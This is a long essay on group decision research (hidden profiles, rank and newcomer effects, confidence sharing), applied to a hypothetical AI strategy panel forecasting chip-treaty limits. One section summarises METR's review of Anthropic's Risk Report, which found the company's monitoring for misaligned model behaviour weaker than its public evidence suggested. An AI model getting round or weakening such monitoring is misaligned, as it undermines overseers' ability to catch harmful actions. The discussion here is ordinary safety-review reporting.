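When Chloe says that inspection research will take years, Dev and Eli can agree because they have read it too, but nobody else can confirm what Dev says about the prototype. Shared facts may therefore seem more reliable, and people may enjoy mentioning facts that others agree with.

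Faulmüller's team tested this explanation against the influence of a first preference. Students read a transcript of an invented discussion in which two colleagues confirmed facts that, on the whole, favoured candidate B. Some of the students had earlier read facts that led them to prefer candidate C. If approval were the stronger influence, these students should have moved to B, but 58% stayed with C and only 19% switched to B. Among students who had preferred B from the start, for whom both influences favoured B, 58% also kept their choice. Approval thus seems to add little to a preference someone already has. But reading that a colleague agrees is weaker than seeing the colleague nod, so approval may have more effect in a real meeting.

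Repeated information can bias people's judgments even when they are warned not to count it twice. Fiedler and colleagues played recordings in which flatmates described four applicants for a room. Each listener heard all the information and worked alone. D was a much better applicant than B, but the recordings repeated B's good points and D's bad ones in slightly different words. Listeners who heard no repetitions gave D about 60 out of 100 and B about 46. With the repetitions, D got 55 and B 56. Warning listeners not to count repeated points made no difference to the bias, and those who were warned gave B 60.

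The bias persisted when the same person repeated a point, even though repetition adds no new evidence. But these listeners did put D ahead of B again. In a third experiment, some listeners learned that the speakers had selfish reasons for repeating points, and they corrected most of the bias in their ratings. They still remembered repeated points about twice as often as other points, so the bias might well return when they next thought about the applicants.

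Faulmüller's students saw the shared facts on all three lists, and 78% of those without a first preference still chose correctly. One likely reason for the difference is that they could look back at the lists and notice the duplicates, while Fiedler's listeners had only their memories. People in a meeting mostly listen, so if Dev and Eli each bring up the shortage of engineers twice, the shortage may feel like four reasons to reject A.

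### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Lightle, Kagel and Arkes thought researchers had been too quick to blame the way groups talk. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, they repeated Stasser and Titus's design with money at stake. Each good point about the candidate a group chose earned its members a dollar, and each bad point cost them fifty cents, so they had no reason to disagree about what a fact was worth. Groups found the best candidate in two of 18 attempts when members handed in their information sheets before the discussion, and in all 12 attempts when members kept them.

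Forgetting explained much of the difference. Students remembered about a third of what they had read. They would have needed to remember 58% for a 50% chance of success, even if they had shared everything they remembered without bias.

A second experiment cut the facts to seven per candidate, and students now remembered 85% of theirs correctly. Pooling these facts without mistakes should have led groups to the best candidate 78% of the time, but they chose that candidate in only 14 of 40 attempts (35%). The groups did share facts, because most filled in the whole checklist, and nearly all then chose whichever candidate scored highest on it.

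Some entries on the checklist were wrong. When a student misremembered a shared fact, the others usually corrected it (124 of 141 times), but nobody else could tell when a student misremembered an unshared fact. In a hidden profile, the unshared facts favour the best option, so the group corrects errors in the evidence for the worse option but not in the evidence for the better one. Lightle and colleagues estimated that if groups had corrected both kinds of mistake equally well, their success rate would have risen from 35% to about 67%.

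Groups also have a legitimate reason to spend so long on shared facts, since three people who remember the same document differently need to work out what it said. If only Dev knows the result of the prototype's last test and he wrongly recalls that it failed, nobody can correct him, so the conversation moves on.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Faulmüller's students had the lists with them when they made their final choice, and three quarters of those with a first preference still chose badly. In Lightle's experiment, each fact had a price and the students only had to add up the prices. Faulmüller's students had to judge how much each fact mattered in a professor, and a first preference could influence that judgement. Strategy meetings are more like the professor task. Bringing documents to the meeting should prevent memory mistakes, but Chloe could still decide that a prototype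 counts for little.

### Whether sharing more facts leads to better decisions

Studies that measured both information sharing and accuracy have had conflicting results. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked three-person groups to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Groups made better decisions when they discussed more of the facts that only one member knew, but discussing more of the facts everyone already knew made no difference. Members' preferences before the discussion also affected the decision.

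In *The role of information exchange in predicting group accuracy* (Lavery, Franz and colleagues, 1999), 39 groups judged how likely each of 36 invented school dropouts was to return to school. On the hidden-profile cases, groups that discussed more unshared facts were no more accurate. Accuracy depended on how good members' judgements were before they talked, and discussion seemed mainly to merge those judgements into one.

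The tasks may account for some of this. A group working through 36 similar cases has good reason to settle quickly on a middle figure, while a group choosing a single winner has more reason to look for the decisive fact. A panel that estimates twenty probabilities in an afternoon is working much like Lavery's groups, and its discussion will probably add little to what averaging its members' estimates would give.

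Doctors did gain from sharing what they knew. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases, with some facts given to all three and the rest divided among them. The physicians brought up shared facts earlier and more often, as students do, but teams that pooled more of their unshared facts made more accurate diagnoses. A doctor who hears the missing symptom can often see what it means, while one missing fact seldom settles a treaty forecast. So sharing facts looks necessary for solving a hidden profile but not always sufficient.

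### Evidence withheld from the public

A recent review of an AI company's safety claims shows how much a few facts can change a judgement when only some readers have them. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. Part of the argument rested on how Anthropic monitors its models when its staff use them, and the public version left some material out.

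METR, an independent evaluator, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the company was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But the examples withheld from the public led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If many outsiders had read the public version carefully and agreed that the monitoring was stronger than METR's reviewers thought, their agreement would have shown only that they had read the same document.

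This was not an experiment, and it had nothing to do with status. Nobody knows the true level of risk, so nobody can check whether either judgement was accurate. It was also not strictly a hidden profile, because Anthropic had all the evidence in the report and chose what to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and relied on the internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing.

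Strategy panels face the same difficulty when a member has signed a confidentiality agreement. Someone who has seen the withheld examples cannot describe them, so the others notice only an estimate that seems oddly high. The member can at least say that the estimate rests on confidential information, so that nobody mistakes it for a hunch. The others must then decide how far to defer to someone whose reasons they cannot examine.

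### How far the experiments apply

Most participants in this research were students, who had minutes to discuss an invented choice that would not affect them. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) used a recent version of the task. The volunteers were 18 to 35 years old, did not know their teammates, and had at most 15 minutes to choose a professor. They were told that one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally. Even with that help, only 23 of the 44 groups analysed chose the right candidate.

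The chair of an AI strategy panel cannot tell members that one option is best or that every fact is equally important, because nobody knows either of those things. This suggests that a panel would do worse than experimental groups that were given such instructions. But its members care about the result and may have weeks to check a claim, call a colleague or come back with a document. They may also know who specialises in what, which strangers in an experiment do not. The experiments leave out rank too, and junior members may have their own reasons for keeping a fact to themselves.

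The experimenters also arranged the facts to mislead. If chance alone decided which six of the panel's eighteen facts everybody knew, the shared facts would on balance favour B only about 6% of the time, and all six would favour B less than once in 18,000 times. Most meetings are therefore probably not hidden profiles, and when they aren't, a group that discusses only what everyone knows will usually still choose well.

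People in a small field read the same forums and hear the same talks, while commercial secrets, diplomatic conversations and half-finished engineering tests stay with one or two people, so chance does not decide which facts everyone knows. If the public facts favour a strategy because, for example, campaigners have publicised its advantages while officials have kept quiet about its problems, a hidden profile becomes much more likely. Nobody has measured how often this happens in AI safety. When Chloe, Dev and Eli hand in matching private judgements, the chair can still compare the reasons they wrote down. If the same six facts appear on every sheet, the panel should hear the other twelve before it takes the agreement seriously.

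## Getting lower-status members' knowledge used

Chloe, Dev and Eli could fail to mention most of their twelve unshared facts even though none of them outranks the others. When Ana and Ben rejoin the discussion, the facts that only Eli knows become even harder to bring out, because he is the newest member and Ana and Ben run an organisation that might one day hire him.

Suppose he knows about a trial of verification, which means checking that states keep to a treaty. His old office once ran a small one with a foreign government. Inspectors took chip makers' delivery records, picked data centres at random and counted the restricted chips in each. The counts matched the records, but the office never published the result. Dev can tell the panel what an inspector's instruments would detect, but he has always assumed that no government would let the inspector in.

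To see how much this fact could matter, suppose the panel thinks there is a 50% chance that states could agree on a workable way to check a cap. It thinks a binding limit is 30% likely with such a method and 6% likely without one. Its overall estimate for a binding limit is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6%, or 18%. If the trial persuades the panel that a workable method is 70% likely, the estimate rises to 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 6%, or about 23%.

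### When a junior member holds the answer

The psychologist Paul Torrance gave problems to the three-man crews of B-26 bombers, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. In *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decisions in B-26 Crews* (1954), he reported that pilots had more influence on decisions than navigators, and navigators more than gunners, even when the pilot was wrong and the problem had nothing to do with flying. In one problem, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He makes $20, but a gunner who had worked this out was less likely than a pilot to get the crew to accept the answer.

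William Caudill found a similar order of speaking at a psychiatric hospital in the same decade. On ward rounds, the most passive junior doctor took part more than the most assertive nurse.

Rank usually comes with experience and a practised manner, so it is hard to tell which of the three people are responding to. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, separated rank from the other two by introducing 78 US Navy students to a partner on videotape. Some students met a Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others met a Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. Each student then did the pattern-judging task that Bianchi and Walker later used, in which the patterns had no right answer and the partner kept disagreeing with them. Half the students also expected the experimenters to release tear gas during the task, and believed that only their own score would count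 for the team.

| Student's rank compared with the partner's | Kept own answer, normal conditions | Kept own answer, expecting tear gas |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 57% | 41% |
| Higher | 73% | 60% |

A common theory of organisations was that under stress, leaders listen less and subordinates give way more. In this experiment subordinates did give way more, but so did the higher-ranking students. This is mildly good news for a panel running out of time, because Ana may be easier to persuade at the end of the meeting than at the start. But she can only respond to what somebody tells her. Driskell and Salas cite a 1971 simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over.

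Andrea Hollingshead's 1996 experiment is closer to Eli's position because its participants had facts to contribute, while the Navy students exchanged only answers. Mixed-status groups made worse decisions than equal-status groups and mentioned the critical information less often, whether they met face to face or communicated by computer.

A newer experiment gave the critical facts to a newcomer. Sydney Phlegar, Kareena del Rosario, Oana Dumitru and Tessa West published it in *Communications Psychology* in June 2026, and the news site Silicon Canals has described it in detail. Two strangers discussed what makes a good airline pilot in an online chatroom for five minutes while a third person, the newcomer, watched a nature video. The three then had ten minutes to choose one of four applicants for a pilot's job. The notes they all read made Candidate C look the weakest, but the newcomer had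 extra notes that made C clearly the best.

Phlegar's team analysed 370 groups that each chose among four applicants, of whom C was the best. When one of the original pair held the extra notes, 28.7% of groups chose C, compared with 15% when the newcomer held them. A random choice would be right 25% of the time, so the groups that depended on a newcomer did worse than chance. In a separate trial, about 75% of people who read all the notes on their own thought C was the best. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from leaving the critical facts with one person, and the loss is larger when that person arrived five minutes late.

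Phlegar's team also varied status by telling participants they had scored in the 40th or 80th percentile on a fake test. Groups chose correctly 23.5% of the time when a high scorer held the extra notes and 16.0% when a low scorer did. That gap is too uncertain to count as an effect, because the data are compatible with anything from slightly lower odds of success when a high scorer held the notes to odds more than two and a half times as high. The researchers suggest that typing hid the signals people usually use to convey rank, and that people normally infer prestige over time instead of reading a percentile. This may be only part of the answer, since a made-up "response style" was enough to move Bianchi and Walker's participants by 30 points. Phlegar's team did not preregister its predictions, so even the newcomer result needs to be replicated.

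An older experiment had more encouraging results for newcomers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. When each member had some clues of their own, groups of people who knew one another and groups of two familiar people and one stranger both did better than groups of strangers. The familiar groups pooled their information, while strangers tended to combine their individual opinions. But every member had useful clues, so a group could neglect the stranger's and still gain from the other two. Phlegar's groups had no such alternative if they neglected the newcomer, and neither would the panel if it neglected Eli's trial.

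### Why senior members share more of what only they know

In *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, the communication researcher Gwen Wittenbaum offers an explanation for why lower-status members hold back. People think better of one another's abilities when they talk about things everyone already knows. Leaders, experts and other high-status members are already seen as capable, so they can more safely bring up facts that nobody else can confirm, and they do so more than others. A high-status member like Ana can begin with "a minister told me last week" and expect the panel to take notes. Eli, who has lower status, gets a safer reception if he talks about Singapore's proposal, which they have all read.

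Faulmüller's experiment found that colleagues' approval added little to a preference people already had. This is compatible with Wittenbaum's explanation, because the experiment tested which candidate people chose and the explanation concerns which facts they mention. Eli could be unmoved by nods and still decide not to risk a claim that no one present can support.

A junior member who does speak may do it too indirectly. In four studies of how pilots would point out a colleague's mistake, Fischer and Orasanu (1999) found that captains generally preferred commands, while first officers mostly hinted. Yet when American captains and first officers rated the same strategies for effectiveness, both favoured appeals to the crew as a team over those based on rank. A hint like "I suppose some people have looked at inspections" is less likely to work than "We're assuming nobody would let inspectors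 in, and I know of a case where a government did." Rink and Kane (2015), in *How newcomers influence group utilization of their knowledge*, similarly propose that groups will respond better to newcomers who say "we" than to those who mark themselves off from the group. This advice may help Eli, but it puts the burden of phrasing on the person with the least influence, so it doesn't excuse the others for overlooking a hint.

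People also withhold facts on purpose. Claudia Toma and Fabrizio Butera (2009) gave groups a hidden profile and led some of them to see the task as a competition. Members of those groups shared less of what only they knew and were less willing to give up their first preference. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's review also found that teams shared more when they cooperated more. Information that only one person has gives that person influence, so someone competing to lead has a reason to share it sparingly.

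AI safety organisations compete in this way because many of them apply to the same few funders. If the panel's conclusion will decide whether Ana's or Eli's organisation gets funded, Eli may prefer to save the trial for his own grant application, and Ana may question it harder than she otherwise would. No discussion technique will remove that motive, but the organiser can reduce it by keeping the panel's forecast separate from grant decisions and asking members to declare what they stand to gain.

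### Remedies and the evidence for them

Psychologists have tried many ways to get groups to use facts that only some members know, and Nicholson (2019) notes that a range of them have had little success on hidden-profile tasks. The remedies below have some experimental support, mostly from small groups of students, but few experiments have tested any of them in groups whose members really differed in rank.

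**Naming each member's field.** Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) gave groups of three students a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. Groups discussed more of these clues when the experimenters announced to everyone who knew most about whom. Telling members privately about their own speciality did little. The benefit seems to depend on the listeners, who learn whom to ask and have a reason to believe a clue that nobody else has seen. A chair can announce each member's field in one minute, but the description has to be precise. People who hear "Eli, who has worked on chip inspections" know what to ask him, while those who hear "Eli, who recently joined us from government" learn only that he is new.

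Identifying the experts can backfire if somebody else has the final word. *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024) reports experiments in which groups suffered when members first learned how well each of them had performed and the worst performer then received the power to decide. Giving power to the worst performer did not cause the harm by itself. Accurate feedback helped people identify the experts, but when they knew that power and performance did not match, they thought the arrangement less fair and expected less success. If the chair introduces Chloe as the authority on ratification and Ana then sets the ratification estimate alone, the introduction may do more harm than good. Whoever makes the final decision should explain beforehand how they will use the experts' answers.

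In Larson's physician teams, the leaders asked more questions than the other doctors and repeated more of the facts that came up. As the discussion went on, they repeated facts that only one person had known at an increasing rate. Repetition helps because such a fact is easily forgotten after a single mention, and a senior person who repeats it gives it some of their own credibility.

But the leader's own view can distort which facts get repeated. In another 1998 experiment, Larson, Pennie Foster-Fishman and Timothy Franz compared leaders trained to be directive with leaders trained to invite participation. Groups with participative leaders brought up more facts, both shared and unshared. Directive leaders were more likely to repeat facts, especially unshared ones, but whether their groups made better or worse decisions depended on what the leader knew beforehand. Even with good intentions,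 a chair who already agrees with Ana may repeat her facts about the ministers more often than Eli's about the trial.

Chairs can lower that risk by having members exchange facts before opinions. Jarrett (2010) describes research by Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt in which groups that began by sharing their preferences paid less attention to the information members contributed, and so failed to reach the best decision. The panel's collector should therefore still gather private estimates in advance, but show members the written reasons first and the numbers only after they have discussed the facts.

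Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, tested whether disagreement before a discussion helps groups of three choose the right professor. Groups with a dissenter gave unshared facts more consideration, and groups did best when all three members began with different favourites. In a larger experiment with 135 groups, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that dissent raised the success rate even when nobody initially favoured the right candidate, largely because dissenting groups discussed the case more intensively. Dissent raised the rate further when one member favoured the right candidate from the start. It does not always help, though, as Stasser and Titus's divided groups gained nothing from their disagreement.

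Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared such advocates with people who really held the minority position. Groups produced more and better ideas with a real dissenter, even when compared with groups whose advocate was known to agree with the assigned position, perhaps because everyone could treat the advocate's arguments as a performance. The study measured ideas rather than whether groups decided correctly, but the result favours finding a person who disagrees over appointing a devil's advocate.

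Ben works for Ana, so his realistic alternative to playing devil's advocate may be to keep quiet. Being assigned the role lets him criticize a 5% estimate without appearing disloyal, and even half-serious criticism is more useful than none. Eli doesn't need the role because he has a real reason to disagree. If the chair gave it to him, the others might think his report of an actual inspection was part of the act.

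In a **premortem**, an exercise popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Everybody has to supply a reason, so criticism no longer marks anyone out as disloyal. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had students assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods of criticism. This is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. In experiments from 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations of an event when they treated it as certain, though longer explanations may contain more reasons without containing better ones.

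Neither experiment measured whether members shared more of the facts that others in the group lacked. The nearest evidence comes from Adam Galinsky and Laura Kray (2004), who had some groups first read a story that made them think about how events might have gone differently. Those groups then shared more of their unshared clues in a murder mystery and identified the culprit more often. The story was unrelated to the mystery, so the exercise may work by making people less attached to their first explanation.

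A panel can imagine its forecast failing, just as a planning group can imagine its plan failing. The chair can ask members to suppose that it is January 2031, a cap is in force, and the panel's low estimate looks far too low, and to each write down how that happened. One obvious answer is "Somebody found a way to do inspections", which gives Eli an easy opening to speak. To avoid pushing everyone's estimates upwards, the chair should give equal time to the story in which there is no treaty and the panel's estimate looks too high.

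Moving a discussion to text may not get lower-status members' knowledge used, even though nobody can interrupt them. Hollingshead's groups exchanged less information when they typed than when they talked, and mixed-status groups were still at a disadvantage on the computer. People type more slowly than they speak, so they may leave out whatever seems optional, which often includes facts that no one has asked for.

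Removing names creates a further difficulty for Eli. An anonymous note that inspectors have successfully counted chips in foreign data centres omits the best reason to believe it, which is that the writer used to work in the office that did the counting. The collector could add "from someone who worked in export licensing", but on a panel of five that would identify the writer. Anonymity works better for probabilities, which the panel can compare without knowing whose they are, than for first-hand reports.

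### The chair's moves, in order

Suppose that Ana stays for the whole meeting, because she has refused the suggestion that she leave after giving evidence. The chair can still give Eli's trial a fair hearing:

1. **Find the fact before the meeting.** The written sheets ask members what they know at first hand. The chair reads them for anything that appears only once, finds the trial on Eli's, and telephones him. Is he allowed to talk about it? Is there a document? Which government was it? The call also gives him practice in explaining it.
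2. **Announce who knows what.** At the start, the chair names each person's field in a sentence, with Eli's as specific as Ana's, and explains how the group will reach its final figure.
3. **Take facts before numbers.** The chair asks Eli an open question that he can answer in full, such as "What happened when your office tried to check where the chips had gone?" He should have his turn before Ana and Ben have described why they expect no treaty.
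4. **Write it down and check it.** The chair repeats the main points, asks Eli to correct them, and puts the corrected version where everyone can see it, beside Ana's report from the ministers. Nobody else can correct Eli's memory, so any document he can bring is valuable.
5. **Have somebody test it.** Dev should ask how the inspectors would have caught chips that never appeared in the delivery records. Chloe should ask whether the other government was an ally, since an ally's consent says little about China's. If it was, the panel should raise its estimate by less than five points.
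6. **Bring it back once.** When the discussion turns to verification, the chair points to the note and asks what it changes. Once is enough, because Fiedler's listeners gave repeated points extra weight even after a warning, and the chair wants the trial to count fully, without counting double.
7. **Collect private estimates again.** After a short premortem in both directions, members write down a new figure and the facts that moved it. The chair gives no opinion until the sheets are in.

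These steps take perhaps twenty minutes of a ninety-minute meeting, and any good chair would do at least as much for a fact that came from Ana. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and its parts come from experiments on different tasks.

### Signs that the moves are failing

The chair should watch what happens just after Eli speaks. If someone thanks him and the next speaker goes back to Singapore's proposal, the panel has heard about the trial and dropped it. A useful fact normally attracts at least one question, even a hostile one. It is also a bad sign if people ask about Eli instead of the trial, such as how long he worked in the office or whether he was senior enough to know. Those questions are fair to ask once, because his position affects how much he saw, but somebody should then ask about the inspections.

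Another warning sign is that the panel takes Eli's point seriously only after Ben repeats it. The forecast may not suffer, because the panel now has the fact, but Eli learns that he gets no credit for speaking up. The chair can say "as Eli told us" and direct the next question about the trial to him. If Eli only hints at his disagreement once Ana objects, the chair should ask him directly whether he still thinks she is wrong, and why.

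Speaking time is a less reliable sign. For *Information Sharing and Decision-Making in Multidisciplinary Crisis Management Teams* (2018), Uitdewilligen and Waller filmed twelve teams of fire, police and medical officers handling a simulated emergency at the Port of Rotterdam. The teams' performance depended on the order in which members shared information, and the amount they shared did not predict it. Eli could talk for ten minutes without affecting the forecast if everybody had settled on a number before he began.

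The mood of a meeting can also mislead the chair. In Phlegar's study, newcomers with the critical notes reported more disagreement about the task than newcomers without them, while the original members reported no such difference. The researchers suspect that newcomers may feel friction in a conversation that seems smooth to the majority, who are busy with what they all know. According to Silicon Canals, a 2009 experiment by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale found that groups joined by a newcomer from outside their social circle performed better than groups joined by one of their own, but were less confident and thought they had worked together less well.

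The second set of private sheets is a better check on whether the panel used what Eli knew than anyone's impression of the discussion. If the trial appears on both Dev's and Chloe's sheets, even as something they considered and rejected, the panel has used his knowledge. If it appears only on Eli's, the chair should reopen the question of verification before combining any numbers.

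## Weighing how confident people sound

After Eli describes the inspection trial, the panel has to decide how much it matters. Ana says flatly that they can learn nothing about China from a trial with an ally, while Eli says they might learn something. Nobody can look up who is right, so the others will judge partly by how sure each of them sounds. That is often sensible, because people tend to know something about how good their own evidence is, and their tone can convey it faster than an explanation.

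### When sharing confidence helps

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief flashes of six striped patches. In one flash, a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest, and each person privately chose which flash contained it. When partners disagreed, they talked until they settled on one answer. In the first experiment, 15 pairs of fairly evenly matched partners did better together than the better partner did alone.

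The explanation Bahrami's team favoured is that partners tell each other how sure they are and little else. Suppose the contrast in the two flashes differs by Δ, and each person sees this difference with a random error whose standard deviation is σ. A person's sensitivity is s = 1/σ, so sharper eyes mean a higher s. In the model, a person's confidence is the difference they think they saw, divided by their usual error. Over many trials it averages sΔ, with a standard deviation of 1. If the partners add their confidences together, counting a preference for the first flash as negative, the total averages (s₁ + s₂)Δ. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. The pair is therefore as good as one person with a sensitivity of

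s(pair) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Suppose the stronger partner has a sensitivity of 1 and would alone pick the right flash 84% of the time.

| Weaker partner's sensitivity | Weaker partner right alone | Pair's sensitivity | Pair right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 79% | 1.27 | 90% |
| 0.41 | 66% | 1.00 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 0.92 | 82% |

The pair does better than its stronger member only if the weaker member has more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's sensitivity. Otherwise the stronger member should answer alone.

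A weak partner lowers the pair's performance because the stronger partner hears how confident the weaker one is but not how good their eyesight is. Someone with poor eyesight sometimes gets a strong impression by chance, and the pair gives it as much weight as a strong impression from the better observer. If partners could share both what they saw and how reliable it was, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. A partner with a sensitivity of 0.3 would then raise the pair's sensitivity slightly, from 1 to 1.04.

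To test the threshold, the experimenters secretly added visual noise to one partner's images on some trials. Pairs still benefited from working together when both partners had the same amount of noise, but not when the amounts differed. When the weaker partner had less than 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, the pair usually did worse than the stronger partner alone.

Two further experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of learning the right answer. Pairs who could exchange only their answers did no better than their better member, even though they learned who had been right after every trial. Pairs who could talk but never learned the right answer still did better than their better member. This is encouraging for strategy discussions, where people rarely find out who was right. But people have had far more practice at judging how clearly they can see something than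 at predicting treaties.

The threshold also means that whose confidence should count depends on the question. If Dev knows so little about ratification that his sensitivity is below 41% of Chloe's, she should ask him for facts about inspections but not let his hunch about parliaments offset hers.

The gain may not even require talking. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never interacted and took the answer of whichever member was more confident. This reproduced the benefit. On questions that most people got wrong, however, the more confident member's answer was worse than the better member's. Koriat argues that people are more confident in widely shared answers, whether or not those answers are correct. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may feel very sure because the answer comes to mind easily, as it does for others who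 make the same mistake. Likewise, people in a field who read the same forums may feel sure of a claim mainly because it is familiar.

Confidence is also only a moderate guide to accuracy on ordinary questions. In *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026) gave 105 pairs of people two-choice general-knowledge questions. The correlation between a person's confidence in an answer and whether it was right ranged from 0.27 to 0.44, depending on the set of questions.

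Some of Blanchard's pairs matched a habitually confident person with a habitually unsure one. Seeing each other's answers and confidence ratings raised these pairs' accuracy from about 77% to 81%, while discussing the questions raised it from 74% to 84%. Discussion probably helped more because an 80% rating means less from a habitually confident person than from a hesitant one, and partners can learn this by talking. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because the pairs always saw the ratings before they talked, and the accuracy scores came from only ten questions per set. Still, the results suggest that the panel should hold a discussion after exchanging written numbers.

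### Giving unequal people equal weight

Even when people can see that one of them is better at a task, they often fail to act on it. For *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) ran a visual task in Denmark, Iran and China. According to Medical Xpress' *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions* (2015), 98 men worked in pairs through 256 trials each. When partners disagreed, a randomly chosen partner made the joint decision.

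The better member was right in about 70% of the disagreements, yet he gave way to his partner more than 40% of the time. The weaker member followed the better one only about half the time. An arbitrator who always knew the answer would have sided with the better member 70% of the time, and one who knew only their records should have done so every time. The bias persisted when the experimenters showed the men their running scores, paid them for correct decisions, or secretly made the task harder for the weaker one.

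Bang and Frith suggest that people do this to avoid conflict or to spread the responsibility for a hard decision. They add that members of small groups tend to match one another's stated confidence, which makes differences in ability even harder to see.

This mistake is the opposite of deferring too much, and the same panel can make both. Its members might give Ana's view of inspections far more weight than her knowledge deserves because she is famous, and then treat Ben's guess about ratification as equal to Chloe's out of politeness. A chair who tells everyone that all opinions count equally corrects the deference to Ana but encourages the politeness to Ben. It is better to give everyone an equal chance to speak and then ask who has evidence about each smaller question.

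### Following the more confident speaker

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of treating a confident speaker as a well-informed one. Thomas and McFadyen, who named it, proposed that it works because people generally express confidence in proportion to what they know. If so, a listener who wants the same outcome as the speaker can save time by believing whoever sounds surer.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested both halves of this idea. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs on a mock criminal identification task. Both partners saw the same nine photographs, and each also had a police-style composite picture that the other could not see. On the key trials, one partner's composite closely resembled one of the photographs and the other's resembled none. The partners talked for up to two minutes, and then each chose a face.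 Each earned 40 pence if both chose the right face, 20 pence if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed.

Students with the good composite rated their confidence at 70 out of 100 on average, and those with the poor one at 57. The better-informed partner persuaded the other on 61% of trials, and the worse-informed partner did so on 32%. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the poor composites chose the right face only 7% of the time, but students with the poor composites chose it 60% of the time after talking to a better-informed partner. Students with the good composites chose correctly 66% of the time after the conversation, slightly less often than people who worked alone with the good composites in the pilot (73%).

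Pulford's team then replaced the faces with a simpler task, judging which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. This time the better-informed partner prevailed on 86% of trials. In a third experiment, the better-informed partner prevailed on 85% of trials and the worse-informed partner on only 10%. Half the pairs in that experiment typed messages from separate rooms, and they did as well as those who sat face to face, so their words seem to have been enough without tone of voice.

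The heuristic worked best when there was little to discuss. Pulford and colleagues think that people who cannot explain why one shape looks bigger rely on who seems surer, while people comparing faces can discuss details such as ears and hairstyles. The panel's discussion is more like comparing faces, with plenty to argue about and no quick way to settle it.

The experiments also show how the heuristic can fail. In the third, the partner with better evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and partners who answered first tended to be more persuasive whether the evidence was strong or weak. Someone who habitually answers first can therefore be more persuasive without knowing more. Partners who described themselves as more dominant, and who were less open to new experiences, were more persuasive when their evidence was weak, but not when it was strong.

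Larger groups seem somewhat less vulnerable to one confident person. In *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* (Coucke, Heinrich and colleagues, 2024), groups of two to four people chose among four targets by sliding their fingers across a shared touchscreen, without speaking or seeing one another's faces. Groups were more likely to choose answers that members had privately rated with high confidence. This effect was weaker in larger groups, especially for members who were wrong. The groups did better than their average member, but only 11 of the 44 did better than their best member.

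Pulford's students had no reason to bluff, because they earned nothing unless they agreed. Panel members who hope for money from the same funder have mixed motives, and Pulford and colleagues leave open whether the heuristic still works there. An experiment with advisers suggests how it might go wrong. In *Self-competence increases the willingness to pay for social influence* (Hertz, Tyropoulou and colleagues, 2020), people competed with a rival to advise a client on which of two urns held a coin. About four in five gave up some of their own pay at least once to make the client more likely to choose them, even though being chosen earned them no money. They were most likely to do so after the client had ignored advice that turned out to be right.

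Hertz's team also describes an earlier experiment with the same game, in which advisers stated higher confidence while the client was ignoring them and became more cautious once they had influence. So how confident a speaker sounds can reflect how much attention they are getting as well as how much they know. Eli may overstate the importance of his trial on the third attempt because the panel passed over his first two attempts, and Ana can include a few qualifications because people will take her advice anyway.

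### Overconfidence, status and being found out

If sounding sure wins influence, overconfident people will gain some influence they have not earned. Anderson, Brion and colleagues (2012) reported evidence of this in *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*. In one of their studies, MBA students marked the names and events they recognised on a list, without knowing that the researchers had invented some of them. Students who claimed to know more of the invented items later had higher status in their project groups. Overconfident people also tended to talk more and look more at ease, which strangers read as competence. Their colleagues saw them as good at the work, not as boastful.

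In *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) tested whether overconfident people lose this advantage once their group learns how well they actually performed. In three studies, group members still viewed them positively after learning this.

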